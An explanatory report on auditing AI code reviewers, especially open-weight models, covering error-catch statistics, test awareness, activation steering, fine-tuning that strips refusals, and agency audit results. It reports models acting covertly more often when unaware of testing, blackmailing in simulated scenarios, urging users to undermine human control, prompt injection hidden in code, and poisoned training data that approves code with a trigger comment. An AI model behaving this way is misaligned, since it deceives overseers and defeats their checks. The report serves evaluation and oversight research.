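Suppose an auditor wants to know how well GLM-5.2 finds faults in code. The auditor saves the weights, fixes the prompt and settings, and plants 150 errors, each in a different program. GLM-5.2 catches 90 of them, so its catch rate is 60%. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the auditor reports 60%, plus or minus 8 points. The auditor also needs to include programs without errors, because a reviewer that rejected every program would catch all 150 that have errors.

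The interval accounts for chance in which errors the auditor planted, but not for the possibility that planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones. It would be wider if the auditor had put five errors in each of 30 programs, as Song did, because a reviewer that misreads one program may miss all five. If the results for errors in the same program had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be √(1 + 4 × 0.2) times as wide, or about 10.5 points either way.

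Another team can now run the same model on the same programs to check the auditor's procedure, or plant 150 new errors to see whether the result holds more widely. With new errors, the two catch rates could easily differ by up to 11 points by chance, so a result of 52% wouldn't contradict the first one.

Next, the auditor gives the same programs to Kimi K3, which catches 75 of the errors.

| | Kimi K3 caught | Kimi K3 missed | Total |
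|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 caught | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| GLM-5.2 missed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 150 |

Both models missed 45 errors, or 30%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 40% × 50% = 20%, or 30 errors. The correlation between their misses is

(0.30 − 0.20) ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.41.

The pair catches 105 errors, which is 15 more than GLM-5.2 alone. To see whether Kimi K3 accounts for the gain, the auditor should also have GLM-5.2 review everything a second time. If the second review finds 12 of the errors GLM-5.2 missed at first, Kimi K3's advantage is only three errors, which could easily be chance. If it finds only two, using a different model has clearly helped.

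### When the model under review has open weights

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors couldn't examine a model rigorously if they could only send it questions and read the answers. The argument has since become stronger, because many models now recognise tests and may behave better during them.

With open weights, an auditor can run a model on the same task thousands of times and change one thing at a time, for example by editing the model's written reasoning halfway through a task and letting it continue. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this to o3 in a joint project with OpenAI. Its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of cases normally and in 24.2% after the researchers removed its remarks about being in a test. In another comparison, adding such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.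 Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation because o3 is closed, but anyone with the right hardware could run the same experiment on an open-weight model.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so in writing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and found that most almost never mentioned a test. A model's activations may reveal awareness that its text omits. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

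Researchers can also change the activations, a technique called steering. They record a model's activations as it reads two contrasting texts, such as one about a test and one about real use. They subtract one set from the other, then add the difference to the model's activations while it works on a task. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model that researchers had trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program uses) only during tests. Steering made the model act as if it were in real use. The researchers knew this was the right result because they had trained the behaviour themselves.

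*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that making the open-weight model Qwen3 less aware that it was being tested doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks. A test that only sent requests to the model would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

But steering can mislead auditors too. UK AISI repeated an Anthropic steering experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. As a control, the team steered GLM-5 with two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that the control steering changed the blackmail rate as much as steering meant to reduce test awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to none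 and made GLM-5 say more often that it was in a test.

An increase in bad behaviour after steering therefore doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the test. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect. Open weights let outsiders try controls that cast doubt on a developer's method.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't show when asked. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems, and training on 30 worked examples raises this to 80% on new problems. The model probably had most of the ability already, because 30 examples are too few to teach it. Fine-tuning can also show what a model will do without its safeguards. *Kimi K2.5: Frontier Power, Scarce Safeguards* describes an independent evaluation that cut Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, with less than $500 of computing,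 while preserving its core abilities. Testing only the original version would have badly understated the risk, since anyone who downloads the weights can make the same change.

### What audits of open-weight models have found

CAISI's audit of GLM-5.2 shows the more ordinary benefits of having the weights. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers and reproduced two sets of Z.ai's published results to check that the setup worked. It then compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models.

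| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Fixing reported software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Exploiting known security flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

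Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Code and transcripts can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model reviewing them. None of the 31 public attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model, though not as long as closed American models.

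CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, so the safety results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Even so, GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier audit, perhaps because the setup was different, so even results for a published model need a full description of the test.

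Agarwal's audit shows how much the setup can matter. It compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the published weights running on another company's servers.

| Result | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty score | 94% | 51% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused or didn't answer harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

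Moonshot's filter explains much of the last row, because it returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests. The other differences are harder to explain, because the version on Moonshot's service reasoned before answering and the published weights were run without reasoning. The audit therefore can't separate the effect of the filter from that of reasoning. Running the published weights with reasoning switched on would help separate them.

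Agarwal also read 100 of the blackmail transcripts and found that Kimi K3 recognised the test in every one. The two judge models detected this recognition less often, GPT-5.4 in 93 transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73. The judges saw shortened transcripts, which may explain many of the misses. But an audit that relied on Claude alone would have understated how often Kimi K3 recognised the test.

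Auditors also need to test in more than one language. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### What open weights don't solve

An open-weight model isn't necessarily a good reviewer. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Kimi K3 and both GLM models were hardly better than chance at telling wrong code from correct code, though most of the closed models did little better. GLM-5.3 did much better at writing code, completing 51% of its chains, about the average for the ten models. An auditor therefore can't judge how well a model reviews code by how well it writes it.

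The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. UK AISI put the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that CAISI found a gap of about that length on a wider range of tests. Delays this long matter for review because Claude's J rose from 0.03 to 0.15 in the four months between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5.

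Large models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Just holding the weights would take 12 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. An auditor can pay another company to run the model, but then confidential material leaves the auditor's machines.

Published weights don't show what data a model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index found that Moonshot had published the final weights of Kimi K2.5, but not its training code or the weights from before post-training. Without the training data, an auditor can't check whether the author and reviewer models learned the same mistake from the same source.

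A reviewer may have been trained on the outputs of the model whose code it reviews. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Moonshot didn't respond. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on other models' answers may explain Kimi K3's mix of strengths and weaknesses. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, Kimi K3 would be a less independent reviewer of Claude's code than one would expect from a different company's model.

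A published model can also have a hidden fault. For example, an attacker could put material online that teaches a model to approve any code containing a certain comment. Research by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that attacks on training data may be easier than people had believed. The auditor's 150 planted errors wouldn't reveal the fault unless one of the programs contained the comment. The checksum wouldn't reveal it either, because it shows only that everyone has the same file. Researchers can search the activations for signs of the fault, but they may not know what to look for.

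### What access to closed models could provide instead

Developers can give auditors many of the same benefits without publishing the weights. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have, at minimum, a model's full written reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, outside testers should be able to use it too. Apollo suggests doing the most sensitive work in isolated environments to protect the developer's secrets. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from this access, but its results with o3 are a strong argument for granting it.

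| What the auditor needs | With open weights | With access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The same version later | Keep a copy | The developer agrees to keep the version available |
| Confidentiality | Run the model on the auditor's machines | Run it in an isolated environment that both sides accept |
| Fewer refusals | Fine-tune the model | Use a version with fewer safeguards |
| A view inside the model | Read the activations directly | The developer provides the activations |
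| A repeat by another team | Get the weights and the hardware | Get the developer's permission |

Some auditors already have part of this access. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI can switch off developers' filters for hacking-related requests, but doing so carries risks. On 28 July 2026, during a test with the filters off and open internet access, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Auditors who test less restricted models therefore need strong safeguards of their own.

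OpenAI raised METR's token limits during the investigation, after the first visit had ended. A developer could instead agree in advance to provide a fixed model version, a high token limit and no filters whenever a serious incident occurs. It could still withdraw that access later, so the auditor should also run an open-weight reviewer on any records that others will be able to see. Other teams could then repeat that part of the audit without asking the developer.
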